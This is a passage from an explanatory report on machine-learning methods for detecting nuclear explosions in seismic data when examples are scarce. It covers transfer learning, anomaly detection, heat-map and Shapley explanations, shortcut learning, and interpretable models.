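The language training seems to matter, at least for some tasks. When the team started the same design from random numbers, the average error in direction on a Chinese data set rose from 33.6 to 44.5 degrees, but the error in distance fell slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that seismic records resemble sentences in that a few short stretches hold most of the information. This idea is appealing but hard to test.

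Ten percent of the data was still between about 72,000 and 103,000 records, and nobody working on nuclear explosions has that many. When trained on that tenth, SeisMoLLM had an average error in direction more than twice the 11.3 degrees it achieved with the full training set. The rival network, trained on all the data, had an average error of 23.9 degrees, which was also better than SeisMoLLM's result with a tenth of it. Wang and colleagues did not test the model on explosions.

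*Are Seismic Foundation Models More Than Glorified Feature Extractors?* (Laurenti, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) examines such networks more closely. Foundation models are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The team trained nine versions of a network on about 3 million recordings. The versions differed mainly in what they had to learn, such as reconstructing a recording or filling in hidden parts of it. The team then froze each version and tested it on three new tasks, once with all the available labels and once with only about 100.

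One task was to tell whether a small earthquake came before or after the large one that struck Norcia, Italy, in 2016. With 100 labels, the best version got 85.5% right, compared with 82.4% for a network that other researchers designed for this task alone. With all the labels, the specialised network was more accurate, at 99.2% compared with 96.7%. This supports the main claim for transfer learning, that it helps most when labels are scarce, though the advantage was only about three percentage points. On another task, picking the arrival of the first P wave, the specialised network did better even with 100 labels.

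No version was best at everything. When the team added the hidden-parts exercise to its best classifier, it became 6.9 points more precise at picking P waves but 9.6 points less accurate at the Norcia task. Making the network about eleven times larger didn't remove the trade-off. Laurenti and colleagues conclude that these networks extract useful features but fall short of the general ability people expect of a foundation model.

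For rare events, the spread between versions is the more worrying result. With 100 labels, the nine versions scored from 50.6%, about chance, to 85.5% on the Norcia task. Success in the first round of training was also a poor guide to how useful a version's features would be. One version's predictions of ground motion had collapsed into a flat line, yet its features scored about 4.5 points higher than those of a version whose predictions looked right. A developer would therefore need labelled examples to find out which pretrained network suits the task, and six explosions are too few to choose between nine candidates.

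### Building in what physicists already know

Developers can also give a model knowledge that it would otherwise need examples to learn. Kong's team did this in 2022 by feeding the P/S ratio into a network, which improved its results in new regions. Two years later, Kong and colleagues tried putting the same knowledge into the training penalty:

total loss = disagreement with the true labels + λ × disagreement with the P/S rule.

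The rule classifies an event as an explosion if its P/S ratio is above 1 and as an earthquake otherwise, and λ sets the weight given to the rule. A network trained this way doesn't need the P/S ratio once in use, so it would be easier to run.

The team again trained on three regions of the western United States and tested on the fourth. To their surprise, the rule clearly helped in only one region, Mount St. Helens. It made little difference in two others and worsened results in Nevada. The network that received the ratio as an input did better in every region.

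The problem was the rule, which is wrong for about 10% of the earthquake samples and 35% of the explosion samples, or 24% of all samples. During training, the penalty pushed the network towards the wrong answer on all of these. When the researchers removed them, the penalty helped in all four regions, though only slightly in one. As they put the samples back, the benefit shrank, and in the Salton Sea region it disappeared once about 10% of the samples broke the rule. This experiment identifies the cause, but nobody could remove such samples from a set of new events, because that requires knowing the answers.

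A rule of thumb seems safer as an input, where the network can learn how far to rely on it, than as a penalty that treats it as true. Stricter laws are better suited to penalties. Thorossian gives the example of arrival times. If a network estimates when waves from one event reached five stations, some place and time of origin must fit all five arrivals, and training can penalise estimates for which none exists. This constraint holds for nuclear tests as well as earthquakes, so a network can learn it from earthquakes alone. It helps analysts locate an event but does little to help them identify its cause.

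### Learning only what is normal

Anomaly detection needs no examples of the rare event. Developers train a model only on ordinary signals, for instance by having it compress each one into a few numbers and then rebuild it. The model gets good at rebuilding the kinds of signal it has often seen. When it rebuilds a new signal badly, the system raises an alarm.

This sounds ideal for an event that nobody has recorded, but being unusual and being dangerous are different things. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a signal x comes from an explosion is

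P(explosion | x) = b × P(x | explosion) / P(x),

where b is the base rate. A model of normal signals estimates only P(x), or how common such a signal is. It has no information about P(x | explosion), how often an explosion would produce one. Suppose that two kinds of signal each turn up once in 100,000 recordings. Explosions often produce the first, and a loose cable produces the second. The model will find both equally strange.

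The rarity of explosions makes this worse. If a system flags the strangest 0.1% of a million signals, it raises 1,000 alarms. Even if these include all ten explosions in the data, the other 990 are false alarms, set off by things like broken instruments, rockfalls and odd earthquakes.

Some natural events, like the Rock Valley earthquakes, can reasonably be suspected of being nuclear tests. *Hypothesis Tests on Rayleigh Wave Radiation Pattern Shapes* (2021) examines one of those earthquakes and similar events near other test sites, including one under the Kara Sea near Russia's site on Novaya Zemlya and a shallow one near China's at Lop Nor. All of them may have started within 7 km of the surface, which is shallow enough to reach by drilling, so their depth alone could not rule out a nuclear test.

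An explosion can also fail to stand out. Rob Abbott, a seismologist at Sandia, told Eos that an explosion can sometimes look "very earthquake-like". A small, muffled test might resemble the thousands of quarry blasts that the model has learned to treat as normal. If the archive of ordinary signals contains a secret test, the model will have learned to treat that as normal too.

A more modest use of an anomaly detector is to run it alongside a classifier. If an input is unlike anything in the training data, that is a reason to distrust the classifier's answer, whatever it is, and to pass the signal to an analyst. The detector doesn't need to determine whether the signal is dangerous.

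### What each method assumes about the unseen event

| Method | What has to be true of the unseen event | An event that would break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies | It differs from recorded explosions only in the ways the developers varied | A test in a kind of rock that no record covers |
| Reweighting | It resembles the few recorded explosions, and developers know roughly how rare it is | A new type of test, however heavily they weight the old ones |
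| Chemical surrogates | It shakes the ground much as a chemical explosion would | A nuclear test in a chamber that muffles the two kinds of explosion differently |
| Simulation | The simulation includes everything that shapes its signal, over a wide enough range | A test in a vessel thicker than any the team simulated |
| Transfer learning | The features that describe common events also set it apart | An explosion that differs from a collapse only in details the network ignores |
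| Built-in physics | It follows the rule | An explosion with unusually strong S waves |
| Anomaly detection | It looks unlike all the ordinary signals | A small test that looks like a quarry blast |

A muffled nuclear test in a new country could break nearly all of these assumptions at once. Developers can still check some of them beforehand by testing one method against another. Physicists could tune a simulation to the unmuffled tunnel explosion of 2023, use it to predict the signal from the 11-metre chamber, and compare the prediction with what the instruments recorded in September 2026. If the two disagree, a classifier trained on that simulation would be trained to detect the wrong signal. If they agree, a nuclear explosion in the same chamber might still behave differently from a chemical one, and more chemical tests could not show whether it would.

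## Can the reasons for a network's decision be recovered afterwards?

A network trained on chemical explosions, simulations or altered copies may learn something peculiar to those substitutes, and there are too few nuclear explosions to reveal the mistake by testing. Developers would therefore like to examine the reasons for the network's decisions. They cannot read these from its thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, so they use separate methods, called after-the-fact explanations, to estimate what led the trained network to an answer. Some methods produce a heat map of the parts of the input that raised the score. Others divide the score among the input's features.

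### Drawing a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, described a method for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the input in one layer after another. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter has found its pattern. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where filters tend to respond to whole patterns and the maps still record where each pattern occurred. It has four steps:

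1. Choose a class, such as "explosion", and calculate the gradient of its score for every number in every feature map. The gradient is how fast the score would change if that number rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients over each map. This average is the map's weight.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
4. Set negative values to zero and stretch the result to the size of the input.

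In symbols, if y is the score, A_k(i) is the number at position i in map k, and Z is the number of positions,

w_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i), summed over positions, and

heat(i) = max(0, Σ w_k × A_k(i)), summed over maps.

Suppose a network has two feature maps covering four moments of a signal, with values (0, 4, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 3, 1) and weights of 0.5 and −0.2. The weighted sum is (−0.2, 2.0, −0.1, −0.2). Replacing the negative values with zero gives the heat map (0, 2, 0, 0), which marks only the second moment.

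Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those parts of a photograph probably belong to some other class. As a result, an analyst checking an alarm can't see evidence against an explosion on the map. The map is also coarse (14 by 14 squares for the photographs in the paper). Because the method averages gradients over the whole map, a pattern that raises the score at one moment and lowers it at another can get a weight near zero.

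### What Kong's network relied on

Kong and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to their network for telling explosions from earthquakes, and to a version that received spectrograms, which are pictures of a signal's frequencies over time. They grouped the records by distance from the event in 20 km steps and averaged the Grad-CAM heat maps in each group.

For earthquakes, the weights were high on the P wave, the S wave and the time between them, and dropped sharply just after the S wave. Beyond about 100 km, the network relied more on the S wave and the P coda (the trailing vibrations after the P wave), probably because P waves are weak at that range. For nearby explosions, it relied mainly on the P wave, which fits the fact that explosions produce few S waves. For more distant explosions, the weights were highest on later parts of the record.

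The spectrogram version relied on high frequencies in the P wave and low frequencies in the S wave. The most important frequencies fell with distance for earthquakes but not for explosions. Kong and colleagues suspect that event size explains this difference. The earthquakes recorded at short range were mostly small ones, which produce higher frequencies, while the explosions were of similar size at every distance. If they are right, the frequencies the network relied on partly reflect which earthquakes happened to be in the data.

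The team concluded that the emphasis on P and S waves matches seismologists' experience and supports the network. It also suggested trying other frequency bands for the P/S ratio. The team called its interpretation preliminary, partly because the P coda seemed to matter in one version of the network but not the other.

The match with experience is fairly weak support. P and S waves stand out in most records, so almost any successful network would use them, even one that had learned how the rock at a particular site alters a P wave. The network also did much worse in regions that were not in its training data, and the averaged heat maps showed no obvious sign of this.

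### Dividing up a score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they share out a payoff among players who earned it together. For a network, the players are features and the payoff is the score. The value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of features, v(S) is the score when the network receives only the features in the set S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. This is the average rise in the score when feature i joins, over all the orders in which the features could join.

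The number of sets doubles with each extra feature. A 30-second record from a three-channel seismometer holds 9,003 measurements, and nobody could run a network on 2^9,003 combinations. In *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection*, Abdullin, Anikiev and Bin Waheed (2025) therefore treated each channel as one feature: east–west motion (E), north–south motion (N) and vertical motion (Z). They used PhaseNet, the network that Myren's team retrained on Italian earthquakes, and replaced any channel left out of a set with zeros. Three channels need only eight runs. The scores below are invented examples for one signal.

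| Channels the network receives | Event score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| E | 0.70 |
| N | 0.70 |
| Z | 0.55 |
| E and N | 0.75 |
| E and Z | 0.90 |
| N and Z | 0.90 |
| E, N and Z | 0.95 |

With three features, the weight in the formula is 1/3 when S is empty or holds both other channels, and 1/6 when it holds one of them. For the east–west channel,

φ_E = (0.70 − 0.05)/3 + (0.75 − 0.70)/6 + (0.90 − 0.55)/6 + (0.95 − 0.90)/3 = 0.30.

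The other two channels also have values of 0.30. The three values add up to 0.90, the difference between the score with every channel and the score with none. Despite the equal values, removing Z lowers the score by 0.20, while removing only E or only N hardly lowers it, because those two channels largely duplicate each other.

Abdullin and colleagues found the same kind of duplication in records of small earthquakes caused by hydraulic fracturing in British Columbia. In over 80% of the windows they tested, each horizontal channel added less when the other was present. For S waves, the mean absolute values were 0.36 for the east channel (E), 0.33 for north (N) and 0.19 for vertical (Z). A seismologist would expect higher values for the horizontal channels because S waves move the ground mostly sideways.

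For P waves, the team concluded that the network relies mainly on vertical motion, an explanation that is easy to accept unchecked because it also agrees with the textbooks. The vertical channel did have the largest value in about half of the windows, but its mean value was the lowest of the three (0.30, against 0.31 for E and 0.33 for N). When the team removed it, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, rose from 0.964 to 0.972. The difference is too small to show that the vertical channel does harm, but it doesn't fit a detector that depends on vertical motion.

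The team also used the values to screen detections, accepting one only if the average of six absolute Shapley values, three for P waves and three for S waves, passed a threshold. Among 4,500 real events, misses fell from 186 to 140. The values evidently contain information that the ordinary score lacks. This doesn't prove that they describe the network's reasons, because running a network on several altered copies of a signal could improve its decisions even if they don't.

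### The network that saw curtains

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used explanations to check whether networks had learned what experts would look for in a spectrogram. The experts expected a network to rely on particular frequencies, which would appear as vertical stripes in a heat map. Anderson and colleagues report that a network trained on everyday photographs, and not yet adapted to signals, sometimes classified a spectrogram as "curtains" and produced the same stripes.

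The heat maps may well have been accurate. Curtains hang in vertical folds, so a network that recognises curtains would rely on vertical stripes. A heat map shows which parts of an image the network relied on, but not how it interpreted them.

The mistake was easy to spot because the label was absurd. A classifier with only two labels, "explosion" and "earthquake", would lack this clue because both labels are plausible. If it had learned to associate the steady hum of one station with explosions, it could answer "explosion" and still produce a heat map that experts would approve of.

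An explanation that looks wrong can be a more useful sign of how reliable a network is. *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations for Robust and Explainable Analysis* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to recognise 18 electronic devices from their stray electrical signals. The network scored perfectly on the test data. The devices ran steadily, so the explanations should have contained long bands at fixed frequencies, but they showed patches of evidence for and against the answer mixed together. When strong random noise was added to the input, the network's average F1 score fell to 0.01. A version trained with noise injected inside the network had explanations with clear bands and kept an F1 score of 0.93. The researchers examined only one signal per device, so this evidence is only suggestive.

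Oak Ridge tried the same technique on 10,000 spectrograms of signals injected into a building's wiring, about 625 for each of 16 classes. According to *Improving Robustness of Spectrogram Classifiers with Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* (2024), the noise-trained network's explanations again showed more coherent bands. But it classified only 82.9% of clean test signals correctly, compared with 87.2% for the ordinary network. Anyone who chose the network with the more coherent explanations would have picked the less accurate one for clean signals, although it usually did better on noisy ones.

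### How explanations exposed a bad test for COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several teams announced networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks and found that they relied mostly on shortcuts. The training data resembled the sets used in the published work, with 408 positive images taken mainly from figures in scientific papers and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

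DeGrave and colleagues combined four kinds of evidence:

- **Outside data.** On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler networks did no better, and neither did a stricter definition of a positive case.
- **Heat maps.** These often highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows, and the edges of the image.
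- **Generated images.** The team trained another network to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. It altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed the side markers and changed the borders.
- **Experiments.** Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the predictions towards the class each marker came from. The shift was larger than when the team swapped random patches of the same size.

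The heat maps suggested that the markers affected the networks' decisions. The strongest evidence came from the experiments, which confirmed this by changing the markers and leaving the lungs unchanged. Outside data alone could not have settled the question, because some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. For example, the networks could recognise a patient's sex and position in both collections, and either could be linked to the diagnosis.

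The team had another 1,596 positive images from Spain to test on, and the shortcuts lay in places that were visibly irrelevant to pneumonia, such as a letter in the corner of the picture. A developer of explosion detectors would lack both advantages. In a seismic record, the hum of an instrument runs underneath the P wave, so a heat map that highlights the P wave can't show which of the two the network used. X-rays have similar hidden shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative cases in one popular COVID-19 collection, though not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Sharpness affects the whole picture, so a heat map can't mark it in one spot.

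Shortcuts are easier to catch when a model's inputs have names. Kharita and colleagues, for example, found "hour of day" among their model's most useful inputs.

### Checking that a map depends on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change. In another test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled training labels. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

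Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had offered as a sharper version of their own maps. The maps from the two failed methods hardly changed when the network's numbers were made random. They were attractive because they traced the outlines in the photograph, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network.

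Both studies of electrical signals used Integrated Gradients. After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the method's maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs were scrambled, so evidence for the answer could appear as evidence against it. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging by eye could mistake such a map for a genuine one.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of these tests depends on the data. When the researchers built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too. Whatever the data, a pass shows only that the map responds to what the network has learned, so the Oak Ridge maps might have passed even though the network's output was "curtains".

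### Three measures, three verdicts

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if it convinces a reader. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that people's opinions don't help judge faithfulness. It has to be calculated instead, and the usual methods can give conflicting results.

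Measures of an explanation's quality can disagree, as the invented signal in the table shows. Suppose one explanation names the east–west channel (E) as the most important and another names the vertical channel (Z). "Sufficiency" measures how well the score holds up when the network receives only the named part. The score is 0.70 with E alone and 0.55 with Z alone, so the first explanation is better by this measure. "Comprehensiveness" measures how far the score falls when the named part is missing. The score falls to 0.90 without E and to 0.75 without Z, so the second explanation is better by this measure. The two channels have equal Shapley values.

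Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third common measure can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. They argue that asking for a "faithful" explanation is not specific enough, and that evaluators have to choose a measure and justify it by the purpose. For instance, an analyst who suspects that a faulty vertical sensor caused an alarm needs to know what happens without that channel. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "why a husky?" from "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" and finds that existing measures mostly cover the first, simpler question. Monitoring agencies usually need to answer the second kind, such as why a signal looks like an explosion and not a collapse.

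Other recent work also raises doubts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the faithfulness of explanations an open validation problem, because researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly and must rely on indirect measures. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem to training, which rewards correct predictions without tying them to quantities a person could read.

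Even a perfect explanation would describe only the model, and a model can predict an outcome reliably without working the way nature does (Oh and Jin, 2026, *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*). Kong's heat maps are therefore a good reason to try new frequency bands in the P/S ratio, but only physics or new measurements can show that explosions differ from earthquakes in those bands.

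### Leaving out one explosion

Models that fit the same few examples equally well can have very different explanations. In the earlier example with twelve events and 1,000 meaningless features, about 22 pairs of features fitted by chance. If the developer leaves out one explosion, about 87 pairs fit the remaining eleven events. A model trained on those eleven may well use a pair that does not fit the twelfth. Its explanation could be completely faithful and still have nothing in common with the explanation of the model trained on all twelve.

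Developers can measure this instability by retraining:

1. Train the network on all six explosions five times, from different random starting points. Explain the same set of signals each time and record how much the explanations vary.
2. Remove one explosion, together with every station's record of it. Train five more networks and explain the same signals again.
3. Repeat this for each of the other explosions, which makes 35 networks in all.
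4. Compare the explanations, for example by the share of the heat map that falls on the P wave or by which feature ranks highest.

If the explanations vary widely in the first step, an analyst should not rely on any one of them. If they are consistent in that step but change when a particular explosion is left out, the network's apparent reasons depend on that event, and a seismologist should check its records for anything odd. Small networks train quickly enough to make this practical. Kong and colleagues trained their networks from five starting points to measure accuracy, but they don't report whether the heat maps agreed.

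It is also hard to check whether the explanations are right. Developers can replace the highlighted part of each explosion record, ideally with real background noise rather than zeros, and see whether the score falls further than when they replace a random stretch of the same length. But with only six explosions, even six successes would be compatible with a long-run success rate of 61%.

Developers can test an explanation method more often by planting known shortcuts in the training data. They can add a faint artificial hum to the explosion records, retrain the network, confirm that its score now depends on the hum, and check whether the method finds it. They can repeat the test with as many kinds of hum as they need. A method that misses planted shortcuts is unlikely to find real ones, but one that finds them may still miss other kinds.

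Stable explanations can also mislead. If all six explosions came from one site, as North Korea's did, every network in the leave-one-out test could learn to recognise that site's rock. Their explanations would then agree closely, but the networks could all miss an explosion at another site.

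## Can a model be built so that each step can be checked?

Developers can build an interpretable model, whose calculation is simple enough for a person to read and check. An analyst can then see the calculation the model used, whereas an after-the-fact explanation of an opaque network only estimates what the network did. The analyst still has to judge whether the calculation makes sense.

### Rules and point scores

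A short list of rules is about the simplest model in which each step can be checked. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors.

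A program found these rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce error by at least one percentage point. That is hard to meet when the data cover thousands of people. With twelve seismic events, classifying one more event correctly reduces error by 8.3 points, so the program would add a rule to fit a single event. Short decision trees, which classify cases through a few yes/no questions in turn, have the same weakness.

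Additive models assign points to each feature and add them up. One of Rudin's examples, which predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years, adds a point for two or more earlier arrests, adds a point for being aged 18 to 24, and subtracts a point for being 40 or older. Anyone can redo this sum by hand. A total of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest, and a total of 2 means 73.1%. Each further point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

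*Designing for Interpretability and Adaptability by Using Weighted Averages* (Agarwal, De La Cruz and Hudson, 2018) describes an additive model built at Sandia for cybersecurity alerts. The model takes a weighted average of how past alerts with the same features turned out. When it wrongly gave an alert an 83% chance of being safe to close, the team listed the contributions and found that the month and the weekday dominated. The team removed the date features because they could not help predict future attacks. An additive model can still be hard to read. In this case, the eleven largest contributions carried only about 18% of the total weight, and the rest was spread over many smaller ones.

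### Stored examples and named concepts

Rules and points work best when the inputs are already meaningful. For photographs, Rudin describes networks that store parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow, and measure how closely parts of a new picture resemble them. The networks then classify the new picture using a weighted sum of these similarities. An explosion detector could likewise show an analyst the stored record that contributed most to an alarm.

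The analyst could see that the model treats two records as similar, but not why, because a neural network learns the measure of similarity. If all the stored explosions came from one test site, the records might match because of the rock at that site.

A concept bottleneck model first estimates features that people have named, then bases its decision only on those features. PNNL says its scientist Emily Mace sorts thousands of signals by pulse shape, timing, duration and place of origin to find the few that might indicate nuclear activity. A concept bottleneck model for that job would estimate those four features and combine them with a short formula.

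This design suits scarce data because much of the learning doesn't need the rare event. The network can learn to recognise an S wave or a shallow source from earthquake records, and only the short formula has to be learned from explosions. But if developers train the network and formula together, the "S wave" score may pick up other information that helps the final answer, such as which station made the record, which would make its name misleading. Training the network separately reduces this risk, and developers can test how well it recognises each concept on ordinary records.

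### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the ones that point to it. Experts can fill in a table where data are missing, and the laws of probability then determine how the evidence combines.

PNNL has used Bayesian networks to assess countries' nuclear programmes. White, Whitney and Gastelum (2013), in *Bayesian Model Development for Analysis of Open Source Information*, describe building several linked models instead of one large one, so that different experts can inform each part. *The Lifecycle of Bayesian Network Models Developed for Multi-Source Signature Assessment* covers a model that predicts how likely a country is to take part in the international nonproliferation regime. The team tested whether the model helped non-experts reach conclusions similar to those of experts. This test does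 not require a list of secret programmes, but a model that repeats the experts' mistakes could still pass it.

Hoffman, Bussell and Brown, in *A Minimally Supervised Event Detection Method*, designed a system for rare events at Sandia, with money from the NNSA. Experts and data each set some of its parts:

1. **Filter.** Each observation gets a score, the sum of aᵢ × Wᵢ / cᵢ over all detectors. Here aᵢ is the detector's reading, cᵢ is the total of its readings over all observations, and Wᵢ is a weight that experts can adjust. An alert from a detector that seldom responds therefore counts for more. The system labels observations below a chosen threshold as uninteresting.
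2. **Expert labels.** An expert reviews the remaining training observations and marks the interesting ones.
3. **Bayesian network.** A program learns the network from both sets of labels. Each detector's reading can depend on whether the observation is interesting and on one other detector.

The team tried the system on 1,000 artificial observations from ten yes/no detectors. The 250 training observations included 13 interesting ones. The filter left 57 of the 250 for an expert to label, but the team used the correct answers instead of an expert's labels. Among the 750 test observations, the system found 26 of the 32 interesting ones (81.3%) and raised 11 false alarms (1.5% of the rest), for a precision of 70.3%.

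About one in 23 test observations was interesting. If only one in 100,000 were, the same error rates would mean that about one alarm in 1,900 was genuine. With only 32 cases, the long-run detection rate could plausibly be as low as 66%.

The network's confidence scores could still have helped an analyst correct most of its errors. Confidence was below 90% for 45 answers, or 6% of the test set, and reviewing these would have exposed 13 of the 17 errors. However, three of the six misses had confidence above 90%, which is worrying.

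I would treat the result as a demonstration of the method. Hoffman and colleagues used synthetic data and counted an observation as interesting only if particular pairs of detectors responded together, which is the kind of pattern their network can represent. They say the method still needs to be compared with others on a range of data.

### A seismic alarm in five stages

Developers can also divide the work into stages, each with an output that a person can check. In an invented example, four stations detect shaking from an earthquake. P waves travel at 6 km per second and S waves at 3.5, so each second between their arrivals at a station adds 8.4 km to its distance from the earthquake (6 × 3.5 / 2.5).

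| Station | P wave arrives | S wave follows after | Distance | Implied start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 02:00:35 | 25 s | 210 km | 02:00:00 |
| B | 02:00:42 | 30 s | 252 km | 02:00:00 |
| C | 02:00:56 | 40 s | 336 km | 02:00:00 |
| D | 02:00:50 | 20 s | 168 km | 02:00:22 |

**Detect a signal.** Software at each of the four stations compares the shaking in the last second with the average over the last 30 seconds. It flags a signal at all four.

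The software links stations A, B and C because their start times match. Station D's start time differs by 22 seconds, so the software treats its signal as a different event.

Circles with radii of 210, 252 and 336 km around A, B and C cross at one point, which places the source in hills with no quarry. A separate estimate puts the source less than 5 km deep.

**Measure the P/S ratio.** After correction for energy lost along the way, the three stations give 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3, an average of 2.0.

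**Combine the evidence.** Suppose that one event in 100,000 here is an explosion and the rest are earthquakes. Suppose also that 60% of explosions and 1% of earthquakes have a ratio of at least 2, which multiplies the odds of an explosion by 60. If 90% of explosions and 10% of earthquakes are this shallow, the depth multiplies the odds by another 9:

odds = (1 / 99,999) × 60 × 9 ≈ 0.0054.

The chance of an explosion is about one in 186. A reviewer can question any of these numbers. For instance, multiplying by both 60 and 9 assumes that depth and P/S ratio are unrelated among earthquakes, which a reviewer can test against the earthquake archive. If 5% of shallow earthquakes had such a high ratio, the 60 would fall to 12, and the chance of an explosion would fall to about one in 930. In a Bayesian network, an arrow from depth to P/S ratio would represent this link.

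Only the 60% and the 90% depend on records of explosions. If the 60% came from six explosions out of ten, its 95% confidence range would run from about 26% to 88%, and the factor of 60 could be anything from 26 to 88. This uncertainty is large, but the reviewer can see where it enters and work out how much it matters. The range assumes that the next explosion will resemble those ten.

Ordinary data can test most of the rest:

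| Stage | Check with ordinary data | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Add earthquake signals to recorded noise, ever more faintly, and count how many the software finds | A muffled explosion with an unfamiliar signal |
| Link | Compare the software's groups with those of analysts for thousands of earthquakes | An explosion hidden in the shaking from an earthquake |
| Locate | Compare the results with the known positions of quarry blasts | Errors in regions with no quarries |
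| P/S ratio | Follow each station's ratios for earthquakes over the years | How high the ratio would be for an explosion in the local rock |
| Combine | Count how often earthquakes get a high final probability | How often explosions get a low one |

Checking each step can reveal which one is weak. At the International Data Centre, for example, linking errors account for many of the automatic events that experts reject.

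Errors also build up from stage to stage. If each of five stages is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right about 90% of the time (0.98^5). For all five to be right 99% of the time, each stage would have to be right 99.8% of the time. A reviewer who caught half the errors at every stage would raise the 90% to about 95%.

Real stages aren't independent. A wrong location leads to the wrong path correction, which then distorts the P/S ratio. When errors cluster this way, more events have no errors, but the affected events may have several that are consistent with one another. Some errors do no harm, such as missing one station out of twenty. The 98% would also be measured mostly on earthquakes, so it might not hold for an explosion.

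### Rudin's case

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, rather than explain an opaque model afterwards. Such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If the explanation disagrees with the model in a tenth of cases, users can't tell which cases those are.

Interpretable models also make it easier to add outside information. COMPAS does not count the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it. An analyst who knows that a mine opened last month can correct the staged system's figures for the region, but has no obvious way to correct a network's score of 0.93. Models that need many inputs also lead to more data-entry mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a 130-entry form has about a 73% chance of containing an error.

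Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy, at least where the inputs are meaningful measurements. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed set of data. Understanding the results let the team correct the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

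Her technical argument is that limited data usually allow many different models to fit almost equally well, and that a large collection of good models probably includes a readable one. This should apply strongly to rare events, since fewer examples rule out fewer models. But the readable model may still be wrong. The 22 or so chance rules in the earlier twelve-event example are all worthless, even though they are easy to read. Being able to read them still helps, because a seismologist would immediately reject a rule about even-numbered minutes.

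Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this proposal and puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the opaque model. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods were. Either rule would be hard to apply to detecting nuclear explosions, because two models that each detect six out of six explosions could still have very different true detection rates. Regulators would have to compare false alarms and performance on surrogate events instead.

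### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) called a restriction to interpretable models "often a severe limitation". They preferred to let developers use any model and explain it afterwards.

The measured loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model varies widely. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common methods on twenty data sets and disputed that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tested a model that predicts from explicit weights on stored examples and found it almost as accurate as the opaque original. But *XNNTab* (2025) includes data sets on which a single decision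 tree did far worse than XGBoost, which combines a long series of trees.

| Test | Interpretable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity alerts (Agarwal and colleagues) | 96.6% accuracy | 97.4% |
| Average of 55 data sets (*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*) | 82.87% accuracy | 83.05–83.33% |
| The hardest of seven data sets for a decision tree (*XNNTab*) | F1 of 0.448 | 0.638 |
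| Handwritten digits (Agarwal and colleagues) | About 93% accuracy | About 99.8% |

XNNTab's own design is a network whose internal features people can read as rules. It scored 0.634 on the data set in the third row, so the design of the interpretable model matters as well as the task. The handwriting result fits Rudin's distinction because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

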